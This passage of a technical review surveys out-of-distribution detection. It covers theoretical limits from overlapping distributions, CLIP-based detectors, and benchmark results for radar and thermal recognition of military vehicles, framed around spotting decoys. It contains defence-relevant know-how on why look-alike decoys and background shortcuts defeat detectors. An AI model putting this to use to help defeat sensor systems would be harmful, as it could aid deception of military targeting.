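Experiments showed the same conflict between modelling and detection. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained a series of models on celebrity photographs and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst models were poor detectors, but beyond some point a better fit to the faces made detection worse. A diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, was trained on ImageNet and detected iNaturalist plants fairly well, but failed badly on Textures. It could often restore texture images after the researchers added noise, even though it had never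 trained on such images.

Earlier researchers had traced the failure in normalizing flows, another kind of generative model, to a focus on relations between nearby pixels instead of on the objects shown. Li and colleagues see the diffusion result as the same failure. Such a model could easily overlook a new object photographed against the usual background.

One proposed fix is to test whether an input is typical instead of probable. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall near it. An input at the centre is therefore atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates. The tester still has to choose which property to check, and the right choice again depends on the kind of novelty.

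### When the measurements overlap

Everything so far concerns what detectors do with their data, but the data also set a limit. If a real launcher and a decoy can produce the same reading, no rule can label that reading correctly every time. The standard measure of separation is total variation distance. For known and novel measurements with densities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

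It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) defines its overlap index as the remainder, $1-\mathrm{TV}$. By a result known as Le Cam's lemma, that remainder is also the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the lemma to telling generated images from real ones and gives the matching limit on AUROC:

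$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a pair of distributions that reaches this limit exactly, so no general bound based on total variation (TV) alone can be tighter. The same mathematics applies to radar returns.

Take an invented sensor that gives one of three readings.

| Reading | Real launchers | Decoys |
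|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

Here TV is 0.4, so the two error rates must add up to at least 60%. Flagging only high readings gives 10% false alarms and 50% misses. Also flagging medium readings raises false alarms to 40% and cuts misses to 20%. An operator who tolerates only 5% false alarms can flag just half of the high readings, chosen at random, which catches 25% of the decoys. The formula caps AUROC at 82%, but the best any detector can reach with these readings is 76%. Reaching 76% requires information about how decoys behave, which a novelty detector doesn't have.

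Further readings can help, but only if launchers and decoys have different distributions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between two different distributions grows with the number of independent samples. In the invented example, a second independent reading raises it from 0.4 to 0.56, so the lowest possible error sum falls from 60% to 44%. Repeated looks at one object from the same angle add much less because they are not independent.

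*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also uses overlap to prove that no learning method can succeed for every possible combination of known and novel data. The proof constructs a case in which the same input can come from either group. This worst-case result rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that any particular decoy is undetectable.

### A theorem about hard look-alikes

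Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove a more specific result. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The detector matches an image $x$ against a description of each known class and keeps the best match:

$$s(x)=\max_c\,\cos\bigl(u_c,f(x)\bigr)$$

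Here $f(x)$ represents the image and $u_c$ the description of class $c$. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so a higher score now means a *more* familiar input. Let $m$ be the average score of known images. Novel images are hard, with margin $\eta$, if their average score is no more than $\eta$ below $m$. For any acceptance threshold $\ell$ below $m-\eta$, the theorem gives

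$$\text{novel images accepted}\ge\frac{m-\eta-\ell}{1-\ell},\qquad \text{known images accepted}\ge\frac{m-\ell}{1-\ell}$$

Because no score can exceed 1, a group with a high average must have some minimum share of its scores above the threshold. With $m=0.80$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\ell=0.50$, the detector must accept at least 50% of the novel images and at least 60% of the known ones.

The theorem needs few assumptions: the score cannot exceed 1, the difference between the averages must be small, and the threshold must be low enough for the formula to apply. It does not require normal distributions. Sekeh and Wisell acknowledge that they have not verified several assumptions behind the paper's other theorems. They report no experiments.

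The theorem is weaker than its summary, which states that no threshold that retains the known data can reject hard novelties. The formulas give only minimum acceptance rates, and the actual rates can differ even when the minimums are similar. Suppose every known image scores exactly 0.80 and every novel image exactly 0.76. These novelties are hard at a margin of 0.05, yet a threshold of 0.78 separates the groups perfectly. The theorem does not cover that threshold because it is above 0.75. The minimums are also low when matches are weak. With $m=0.30$, $\eta=0.02$ and $\ell=0.20$, the guaranteed acceptance rate for novel images is only 10%.

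A companion result connects hardness to resemblance. Let $\delta$ be 1 minus the average cosine between known images and the descriptions of their own classes, and let $\sigma$ be 1 minus the average cosine between known images and the novel images paired with them. The average score of the novel images is then at least

$$1-\left(\sqrt{\delta}+\sqrt{\sigma}\right)^2$$

If the known images match their descriptions closely and the novel images lie close to the known ones, the novel images must also match those descriptions fairly well. With $\delta=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.05$, their average score is at least 0.71. Better training on the known classes reduces $\delta$, which raises this minimum unless the training also moves the novel images away from the known ones. Unlike the limit from total variation distance, this minimum applies to only one way of scoring images, so another score, or a model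 with different features, might separate the two groups.

### Lost in training or never recorded

Two kinds of loss can make a decoy look familiar. The network may discard a difference that the sensor recorded, or the sensor may never have recorded it. Computing features can lower the total variation distance between two groups or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{features})\le\mathrm{TV}(\text{measurements})$$

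Better training can move the left side closer to the right side, but it cannot change the right side.

The Galápagos fur seals from the NINCO test belong to the first kind, since a classifier trained with a fur seal class recognised most of them. The same check could work for decoys if engineers have recordings of them. If a classifier trained to separate decoys from real vehicles succeeds on new recordings, the sensor captures a difference between them. Failure is less informative, because a larger network, or one trained on more examples, might still find a difference.

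*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) analyses why training discards information when all the known classes come from one domain, such as X-rays. Every training image is an X-ray, so recognising this doesn't help the network tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a network that keeps only what it needs to predict the labels retains no information about the domain. The proof assumes complete compression and that domain features are independent of class features. Real networks compress only partly, but the problem also occurs in practice. A detector on a network trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical scans.

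Features from a network pretrained on varied images largely solved that problem. Using them with a nearest-neighbour score, Yang and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 0.9% on inputs from other domains, but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. General-purpose features retain what distinguishes an X-ray from a digit, but can lack the fine detail that distinguishes one disease from another. A classifier trained on radar images of vehicles also covers a single domain, and a radar image of a decoy would be a new class within it, which is the harder case.

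Training can recover some of the lost detail. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a method that uses a pretrained network as a "teacher" while the classifier trains. On ResNet-50 with inputs from other domains, it reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9%. It also improved detection of new classes within the domain, but the paper describes that problem as "largely unsolved".

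Information can also disappear when a network condenses a whole image into one summary. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested seven novelty scores on eight vision-language models. The only score that also compared separate patches of the image with the class descriptions was the best detector on four of the models. They suggest that the patches contain signs of novelty that the summary loses.

No training method can recover a difference that the sensor never recorded. A camera produces the same picture of a steel launcher and a painted copy if the two differ only in weight or contents. Telling them apart requires another kind of measurement, such as radar at a wavelength that passes through the copy's paint and thin skin, or a recording of how each one moves.

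## Have larger pretrained models closed the gap?

A network trained on more varied data should keep more of the details that separate a look-alike from the real thing. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues added two such networks, CLIP and DINOv2, to OpenOOD v1.5 for an initial inspection. Detectors built on CLIP have since become very good at catching distant novelties, but they still miss most close ones. When the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was set to accept 95% of known ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 0.4% of the distant novelties, plants from iNaturalist, and 60.9% of the close ones, from NINCO.

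### Detecting novelty by name

CLIP turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, using a separate network for each. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet moved each image's numbers towards those of its own text and away from those of other texts. To classify a photograph, a program writes a phrase for each known class, such as "a photo of a tank", and picks the phrase whose numbers have the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This requires no training on the known classes.

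MCM, a simple CLIP detector, uses the maximum softmax probability of these similarities as its score. NegLabel also compares the image with "negative" names, which are words for things outside the known classes. Let $h$ be the image's list of numbers, $e_i$ that of known name $i$, and $e_j^-$ that of negative name $j$. The score is the share of the total match that goes to known names, so a higher value means a more familiar image:

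$$\text{known share}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(h,e_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the known share. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and "tank" is the only known name. A photograph of a fern has a similarity of 0.20 to "tank" and 0.30 to the negative name "fern", so its known share is almost zero. A photograph of an inflatable tank has a similarity of 0.29 to "tank" and 0.26 to the closest negative name, "balloon", so its known share is 95%. If the negative names also included "inflatable tank", with a similarity of 0.31, the share would drop to 12%.

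But NegLabel picks the words least similar to the known names, so it tends to leave out the ones that would expose a look-alike.

InterNeg, the detector by Xu and colleagues, compares candidate words with images of the known classes instead of with the class names, because CLIP learned to match text with images, not with other text. It averages 16 images per class and accepts a word only if it is further from every class average than that class's own name is. It then keeps the 2,000 words that pass this test by the largest total margin. This ranking still favours words that match the known images poorly overall, and it has no step for finding the names of look-alikes.

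InterNeg also adapts while in use. When an image looks clearly novel, the program searches for artificial text whose numbers match the image's and adds that text to the negative list. This step accounts for most of the improvement over NegLabel. On four sets of images of plants, scenes and textures, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of novel images. Choosing better words reduced this to 24.1%, and adding the adaptive step reduced it to 14.0%. A decoy would help such a detector catch later copies only if at least one view of it looked clearly novel.

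### Near and far scores

The table gives InterNeg's results with ImageNet as the known data, using the same 95% threshold.

| Test set | Group | AUROC (%) | Novel images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 80.24 | 69.96 |
| NINCO | Near | 84.16 | 60.90 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 93.69 | 32.30 |
| Textures | Far | 96.74 | 18.17 |
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 99.71 | 0.40 |

Known objects in the test images probably explain some of the errors on SSB-hard, but not those on NINCO, whose images Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

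InterNeg, which uses CLIP, averages 82.20% on near novelties and 96.71% on far ones. SCALE, which uses a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, scores 81.36% and 96.53%, and ISH does slightly better than InterNeg on both groups. CLIP's much larger training set has therefore given almost no advantage here. Using CLIP does reduce labelling, since InterNeg needs only 16 images of each known class.

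InterNeg's improvement over earlier CLIP detectors also looks smaller at a working threshold. Its near AUROC is 5.5 points higher than the 76.70% of AdaNeg, its closest rival that needs no training. But it still accepts 65.4% of near novelties, compared with 67.5% for AdaNeg. LAPT, a CLIP detector that does need training, accepts 58.9%.

On CIFAR-100, pretraining helped much more with far novelties than with near ones. InterNeg, which uses a pretrained model, scores 85.45% on near novelties and 96.39% on far ones, about 5 and 19 points higher than softmax probability on an ordinary network. InterNeg therefore scores 11 points higher on far novelties than on near ones, while softmax probability does no better on far ones.

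Larger versions of CLIP narrow the gap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the same detectors on several versions, again with ImageNet as the known data. The number in each version's name is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| CLIP version | MCM, near | MCM, far | NegLabel, near | NegLabel, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32 | 68.06 | 90.15 | 70.65 | 93.66 |
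| Base, 16 | 68.90 | 91.33 | 73.15 | 94.65 |
| Large, 14 | 73.28 | 91.45 | 77.89 | 94.77 |

Between the last two rows, NegLabel improves by almost 5 points on near novelties and hardly at all on far ones. Its gap shrinks from 21.5 points to 16.9, which is real progress but leaves it behind SCALE on near novelties. (Comparisons between papers need care. For MCM on the second version, Xu and colleagues list only 60.11% and 84.77%.)

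One published result, if correct, would reverse the gap. The OpenOOD leaderboard lists CombOOD, a detector on an ordinary ResNet-50, at 95.22% on ImageNet's near novelties and 90.24% on its far ones. On CIFAR-100 its scores are 78.77% and 85.87%, with near novelties harder to detect, as usual. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues copied the ImageNet figures into their comparison but left CombOOD out of their further tests because of problems with its implementation. Its near-novelty score on ImageNet is so far above every other method's that it needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

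### Larger models without captions

DINOv2 learns from images alone, without captions or class labels. An engineer can store its features for the known images, then score a new image by its distance from them, using a method such as Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours. The engineer can also train a linear classifier on the features and compute the score from its logits.

Li and colleagues also applied their linear oracle, which learns from labelled novel images, to twelve pretrained models of different sizes, up to the largest DINOv2. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 95% even with the largest model. They conclude that models learn more of the features that distinguish novel images from similar familiar ones as they get larger, but that this improvement is extremely slow.

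The practical detectors did worse than the oracle at every model size, even when the researchers picked the best of six scores for each model. Much of the gap disappeared when they used novel images to choose which feature directions to measure. A larger model may therefore represent the difference between a decoy and a real launcher without indicating which feature directions the detector should measure to find it.

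### A diffusion model trained on faces

Pretraining can also be narrow. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, took one diffusion model trained on small photographs of celebrity faces and used it, unchanged, for several other kinds of image. Their method, UFCOD, adds noise to an image at ten strengths, and the model estimates the noise each time. If $\epsilon_t$ is the estimate at strength $t$, the method reduces the image to two numbers:

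$$f_1=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2,\qquad f_2=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_{t+1}-\epsilon_t\rVert^2$$

The first number measures how large the estimates are, and the second measures how abruptly they change from one noise level to the next. The detector then compares both numbers with those of 80 to 150 known images, far fewer than it would take to train a separate model for each task.

UFCOD averages an AUROC of 93.7% over twelve pairs of datasets. It scores 99.99% when faces are the known data and house numbers are the novelty, but only 54.7%, barely better than guessing, when CIFAR-10 is known and CIFAR-100 is novel. The paper also gives 77.4% for the CIFAR pair, but only the lower figure fits its reported averages. None of the eight other methods compared, most of them also generative models, exceeds 59% on that pair.

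The paper attributes this failure partly to CIFAR-100 containing all of CIFAR-10's classes, but OpenOOD treats the CIFAR-100 images as new classes. The overlap would also explain very little of the failure. If ten of the hundred classes were known, a perfect detector would still reach an AUROC of 95%, because it would rank the other 90% of images correctly and do no better than chance on the remaining 10%.

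Li, Qin and colleagues also offer a more convincing explanation, which is that two totals can capture the coarse difference between a face and a digit but lose the detail that separates one kind of object from another. InterNeg scores 91.81% on the same pair, so the images themselves contain enough information for a much better result.

### Were the "novel" classes new to the network?

CLIP's training data very probably included captioned photographs of fur seals and donuts. The benchmark counts these classes as novel because they are missing from ImageNet's list, but CLIP has probably learned a good deal about them. Its scores on the benchmark then measure how well it detects objects that are not on the list, rather than objects that were absent from pretraining.

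For a military user, how well CLIP's benchmark results apply depends on how public the object is. They are a better guide to a commercially sold inflatable tank, which may appear in thousands of captioned photographs online, than to a secret missile, which appears in none. For the missile, they are probably too optimistic. The same objection applies to DINOv2, which also learned from a huge collection of images, though without captions.

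The negative words raise a similar problem, because NegLabel and InterNeg draw them from WordNet, which also supplies ImageNet's categories. The candidate words therefore include the names of many test classes, and some of the chosen words happen to suit the tests. Xu and colleagues report that earlier methods picked, for example, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, and "dwarf golden chinkapin", a shrub. A list full of plant names should be very good at rejecting the iNaturalist plants.

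The researchers' own test supports this suspicion. When they replaced WordNet with a list of 20,000 common words, the share of novel images that InterNeg accepted on the four sets of plants, scenes and textures rose from 14.0% to 28.8%. They call the method robust to the choice of list because it still beat its rivals, but an operator would have about twice as many misses.

If analysts know what a decoy is called, they can add its name themselves. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the actual novel classes and got strong results on the CIFAR benchmarks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that this could count as an unfair advantage in a test of novelty. Another method, EOE, has a large language model suggest names for possible novelties, which could include look-alikes that WordNet-based selection leaves out. Even then, the name helps only if the decoy's image matches "inflatable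 tank" better than "tank", and decoy makers try to prevent that.

### Away from ordinary photographs

Most tests of CLIP detectors use everyday photographs of a kind common online. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested detectors on PatternNet, which contains satellite photographs of 38 types of land use and landmark. They treated 19 types as known and the other 19 as near novelties. The table gives AUROC in percent for the base version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches.

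| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 71.85 | 86.81 |
| NegLabel | 65.85 | 98.49 |
| COOkeD | 92.54 | 99.28 |

Negative names raised the far score by almost 12 points but lowered the near score by 6. Words for unrelated things evidently help reject unrelated pictures, but they don't help distinguish one kind of satellite scene from another.

COOkeD averages the probabilities from three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the known classes, CLIP with class names, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested each separately, using softmax probability. On the near novelties, CLIP with class names scored 72.50%, the ordinary network 94.91% and the linear classifier 96.32%. So CLIP's image features contained the information needed to separate these scenes, but comparing them with class names failed to extract it. The linear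 classifier learned to use the features from labelled satellite photographs of the known classes alone.

The combination did not close the gap on other datasets. On close-up photographs of textures, with some texture types held out as novel, it reached 79.40% on near novelties and 97.86% on far ones. On ImageNet, with the large version of CLIP, it reached 81.73% on near novelties and 95.23% on far ones.

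Class names seem to make a detector less sensitive to changed conditions. Adding corrupted and restyled pictures of known ImageNet classes to the test lowered the ordinary network's AUROC on NINCO from 77.66% to 63.91%, and that of CLIP with class names from 75.06% to 66.17%. CLIP may have lost less because class names do not depend on how the training photographs looked. This lower sensitivity could help when a known vehicle appears in fog or under netting, although an AUROC of 66% is still poor.

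Radar images differ more from web photographs than satellite pictures do, because they record echoes instead of light, and a tank can appear as a cluster of bright points. CLIP's training data probably included few radar images with useful captions, so the word "tank" may match them poorly. Infrared images keep more of an object's visible outline, but their brightness depends on heat. The satellite results suggest that for either sensor, labelled images of known vehicles would help a detector more than class names would. They don't show how well such a detector would handle decoys, because the unfamiliar places in PatternNet were not designed to look like the familiar ones.

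## Does the gap appear in radar and infrared images of military vehicles?

Radar images of military vehicles show the gap in one of the most direct public tests, but only when the classifier also trained on outside examples. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a classifier on seven vehicle types. With the outside examples, its detector ranked random noise as less familiar than a known vehicle 99.5% of the time, and a vehicle type missing from training 84.0% of the time. Without them, the rates were 81.7% for the missing types and only 21.3% for noise, far worse than guessing.

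### Ten vehicles on grass

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns sensor data to a class of military object. For synthetic aperture radar (SAR), *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two stages. The software first finds possible targets in a large radar image, then classifies each one. Novelty tests usually cover only the second stage, so the classifier receives a small image that already contains one vehicle.

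According to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than half of all SAR target recognition studies still rely on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset from the 1990s. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory released the dataset. It shows ten vehicles from all sides, with detail down to about 0.3 metres: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), two armoured personnel carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP-2), a scout car (BRDM-2), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7).

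In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17° and then labels images taken at 15°. Networks now label about 99% of these correctly. Liu and colleagues consider the test saturated and its conditions idealised, since the vehicles sit in the centre of the image on open grass.

Researchers turn MSTAR into a novelty test by leaving some of the ten types out of training. The omitted types are near novelties because the same radar recorded all the vehicles under similar conditions. Some pairs are very close, such as the BTR-60 and the BTR-70, which is a later development of it. Training a classifier on the BTR-60 and testing it on the BTR-70 is therefore a small version of the new-variant problem.

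### Seven known types and three unknown

To build a classifier that needs only a few labelled images of each vehicle, Inkawhich, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from public collections. About 90% showed ships, and none showed MSTAR vehicles. The network learned to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images.

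Inkawhich then froze this network and trained a small classifier on its features, using between 1 and 25 labelled images of each of seven MSTAR types. A second version also learned to assign equal probability to all seven types when given one of the ship images or other unlabelled images. This technique, called outlier exposure, took little extra effort here because the images were already available.

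The detector scores an image by its top softmax probability after dividing every logit by $\tau=100$. When the logits are much smaller than 100, the score for $C$ classes is approximately

$$\max_c\,p_\tau(c\mid x)\approx\frac1C\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar z$ the average one. An image therefore counts as familiar when its top logit stands well above the average of all seven.

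For each run, Inkawhich drew seven of the ten types at random as the known ones and used the other three as unknowns. The other test sets contained handwritten digits, random noise, and simulated vehicles on three kinds of background. None of these images had appeared in the outlier set. The table gives AUROC in percent with 25 labelled images per type, averaged over 250 runs.

| Novel images | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
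|---|---|---|
| Three held-out vehicle types | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 61.2 | 93.6 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |

With outlier exposure, the held-out vehicles are the hardest to detect, with performance 12 points lower than on digits and 15 points lower than on noise. These gaps are close to those between near and far photographs for the best ImageNet detectors. If the scores followed the idealised bell curves used earlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles would accept about 2% of noise images and about 59% of held-out vehicles.

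Results on the simulated vehicles are harder to interpret because these vehicles differ from the known ones both in type and in being simulated. Liu and colleagues note that simulations get the background, speckle and vehicle reflections partly wrong, and a detector might respond to any of these differences. The background matters, since changing it from roads to grass lowers AUROC by 10 points. MSTAR's real vehicles stand on grass, which is probably why the simulated images with grass look most like the known ones.

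Without outlier exposure, the detector did worse on noise than on held-out vehicles, the reverse of the usual order. It ranked noise as more familiar than a real known vehicle almost four times out of five. By the formula above, noise must usually have produced a more dominant top logit than the vehicles did. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the figure for noise to 78.7% but lower the one for held-out vehicles to 18.3%. Inkawhich calls the result surprising and leaves the explanation to later work.

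Softmax probability showed the same reversal on CIFAR-100, but by 2.5 points instead of 60. The near/far order evidently depends on how a classifier was trained as well as on how much the novel objects resemble the known ones. Testing this detector only on other vehicles would not have revealed that it accepts static.

Outlier exposure mainly improved detection of inputs far from the training data. It removed 95% of the misrankings on digits but only 13% of those on held-out vehicles. Adding labelled images of the known vehicles mainly improved detection of the held-out ones. As the number of images per type rose from 1 to 25, AUROC with outlier exposure rose from 56.0% to 84.0% on held-out vehicles, but only from 98.5% to 99.5% on noise. The score for held-out vehicles was still rising at 25, so more images per type would probably have helped further.

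### A familiar vehicle from a new angle

Military radars cannot always image a vehicle from the angle used in training, so Inkawhich also scored images of known vehicles taken at a depression angle of 30°, after training on images taken at 17°. A steeper view shortens the radar shadow and changes which surfaces reflect strongly.

Known vehicles at the usual angle and held-out vehicles received fairly different scores, but known vehicles at the new angle of 30° scored about as low as the held-out ones. A threshold strict enough to catch the unknown types would also flag most of the known vehicles at 30°, and a threshold loose enough to accept those would let many unknown types through. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot both catch unknown types and accept known vehicles at a new angle.

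The false alarms would be a serious drawback because the classifier can label many of the flagged images. In a separate test with four known types and 25 images of each, the version with outlier exposure got 81.0% right at 30°.

Inkawhich plots the overlap in scores but gives no error rates for it. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured how often a detector flags known vehicles under changed conditions. The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, adding heavy random noise to help the networks cope with real images. They applied a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range over four networks.

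| Images | Flagged as novel (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulated known vehicles with noise, as in training | 1.3–1.6 |
| Simulated known vehicles without the noise | 48–92 |
| Real known vehicles at similar angles | 16–32 |
| Real known vehicles at about 30° | 82–96 |
| Photographs of small objects | 100 |
| Random noise | 100 |

The detector reliably flagged photographs and noise, but it also flagged nearly every known vehicle at the steeper angle. The steeper-angle result comes from only 114 images of two vehicle types. The experiment included no unfamiliar military vehicles, so it measures false alarms but not how often the detector would miss such vehicles.

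The alarms were also a poor guide to whether a network had mislabelled an image. The networks labelled the clean simulated images more accurately than the real ones, although the detector flagged far more of the simulated ones. At 30°, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot replace a measure of a classifier's performance.

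### Which types are unknown

Inkawhich's figures average over random choices of unknown vehicles, which hides large differences between choices. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on the howitzer, the BMP-2, the scout car and the two personnel carriers, with the other five types as unknowns. They then swapped the known and unknown groups. The table gives AUROC in percent for training on a quarter of the usual images. OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, uses an image's distance from each class average to estimate the probability that it is unknown.

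| Detector | First five types known | Other five types known |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0 | 44.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.8 | 63.1 |
| ViM | 74.9 | 50.6 |
| OpenMax | 74.2 | 61.5 |

All four detectors did worse after the swap, and Mahalanobis distance went from best to worst. When the unknowns were the howitzer, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, nearest neighbours scored 91.1% and Mahalanobis distance 46.3%. The swap changed both what the network learned and what it had to reject, so the experiment cannot show which change caused these results. A good result on one set of held-out vehicles is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the next unfamiliar vehicle, even with the same radar and the same ten types.

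Lee and Kim propose scoring the differences between a new image's features and those of individual training images. With Mahalanobis distance, this raised AUROC from 44.9% to 63.1% on the harder half but lowered it from 91.0% to 86.9% on the easier half.

Their results also show that AUROC can be a misleading measure of how well a detector works in use. They set each class's threshold at the most extreme score among its training images. With all the training images, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 92.9% but caught only 8.7% of unknown vehicles at this threshold. With a tenth of the images, its AUROC fell to 84.9%, and it caught every unknown vehicle but got only 1.9% of the known ones right. With so few images, the covariance matrix probably fits the training set too closely, which makes new images look distant.

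Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods on the combined task of naming known vehicles and rejecting unknown ones. They kept the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72 out of training. Their method, which builds a model of radar reflections into the network's first layer and reserves a region of feature space for unknowns, was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for OpenMax. Networks tested only on known vehicles reach about 99% on MSTAR.

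Xiao and colleagues plotted the features from their basic network, and the unknown vehicles overlapped with two known types, the howitzer and the BTR-60. The plot shows the three unknown types as one group, so it isn't clear whether the overlap with the BTR-60 came from its successor, the BTR-70, though that is the natural guess. After training with their method, the overlap disappeared from the plot.

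### Thermal cameras

Fewer tests use infrared images. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) used DSIAC, a public collection of thermal and ordinary camera images of eight vehicles. Six are Soviet-designed military vehicles, including the T-72 and the BMP-2, and the other two are a pickup and a "sport vehicle". In each round, they randomly chose five types to be known and three to be unknown. They cropped every image to the vehicle and enlarged it to a standard size.

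Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main classifier first picks the closest known type, and that type's yes-or-no classifier then accepts or rejects the image. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for this method and for softmax probability.

| Distance to vehicle | Softmax, visible | Softmax, thermal | Added classifiers, visible | Added classifiers, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
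| 1,000 m | 96.1 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.3 |
| 2,000 m | 89.4 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 3,000 m | 89.7 | 86.1 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| All three combined | 94.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 92.9 |

New types are harder to detect at a distance because the vehicle covers fewer pixels, leaving less detail to distinguish it from known types. On thermal images, both methods scored more than 8 points lower at 3,000 metres than at 1,000. The figures at 3,000 metres are rough because they varied by 6 to 9 points between rounds, more than the difference between the methods. On the combined images, the added classifiers improved AUROC by less than a point. They helped more with the full task of naming the five known types and rejecting the rest, raising accuracy on thermal images from 78.1% to 86.4%, which still leaves about one error in seven.

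These AUROC values are much higher than Inkawhich's 84.0% for held-out vehicles on radar, but the comparison is weak evidence about the sensors. Inkawhich used at most 25 images of each type, and the unknowns in the DSIAC test were sometimes civilian vehicles among armoured ones. In the same study as the DSIAC test, softmax probability reached only 67.7% on CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four unknown. Photographs of a few particular vehicles at set distances vary far less than photographs of cats or ships in general, so a class that was not in training is probably easier to notice. Safaei and colleagues tested no distant novelties on the DSIAC networks, so their results don't show whether detectors handle unrelated objects any better than unfamiliar vehicles in thermal images.

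### The ground around the vehicle

A radar image of a vehicle includes the ground it stands on, and a network can learn to recognise the ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Other researchers had warned about this shortcut as early as 2004.

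The shortcut makes MSTAR's novelty results uncertain. If the ground helps to identify each known vehicle, a detector may flag a held-out vehicle partly because it stands on unfamiliar ground. The detector's test score would then overstate how well it would catch a decoy parked where the real vehicle usually stands. The score could also be too low, if a held-out vehicle stands on ground much like that around a known one. Repeating the tests with the vehicles blanked out would show how much of the detection comes from the background.

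Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a larger, less tidy replacement for MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland and on two kinds of open ground, at depression angles from 15° to 60°. The vehicles are not always centred in the image, and trees or buildings partly hide some of them. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

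The official benchmark covers changed conditions, small training sets and transfer to other datasets, but not the rejection of unfamiliar types. Its results are still relevant to detectors because they show how much images of a known vehicle can differ from the training images. When Shaya trained a network on the two open scenes, it classified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in the city, factory and woodland. Blanking out the background in training and testing raised accuracy in those other scenes to 30.8%, so the network had been relying on background features that caused errors there.

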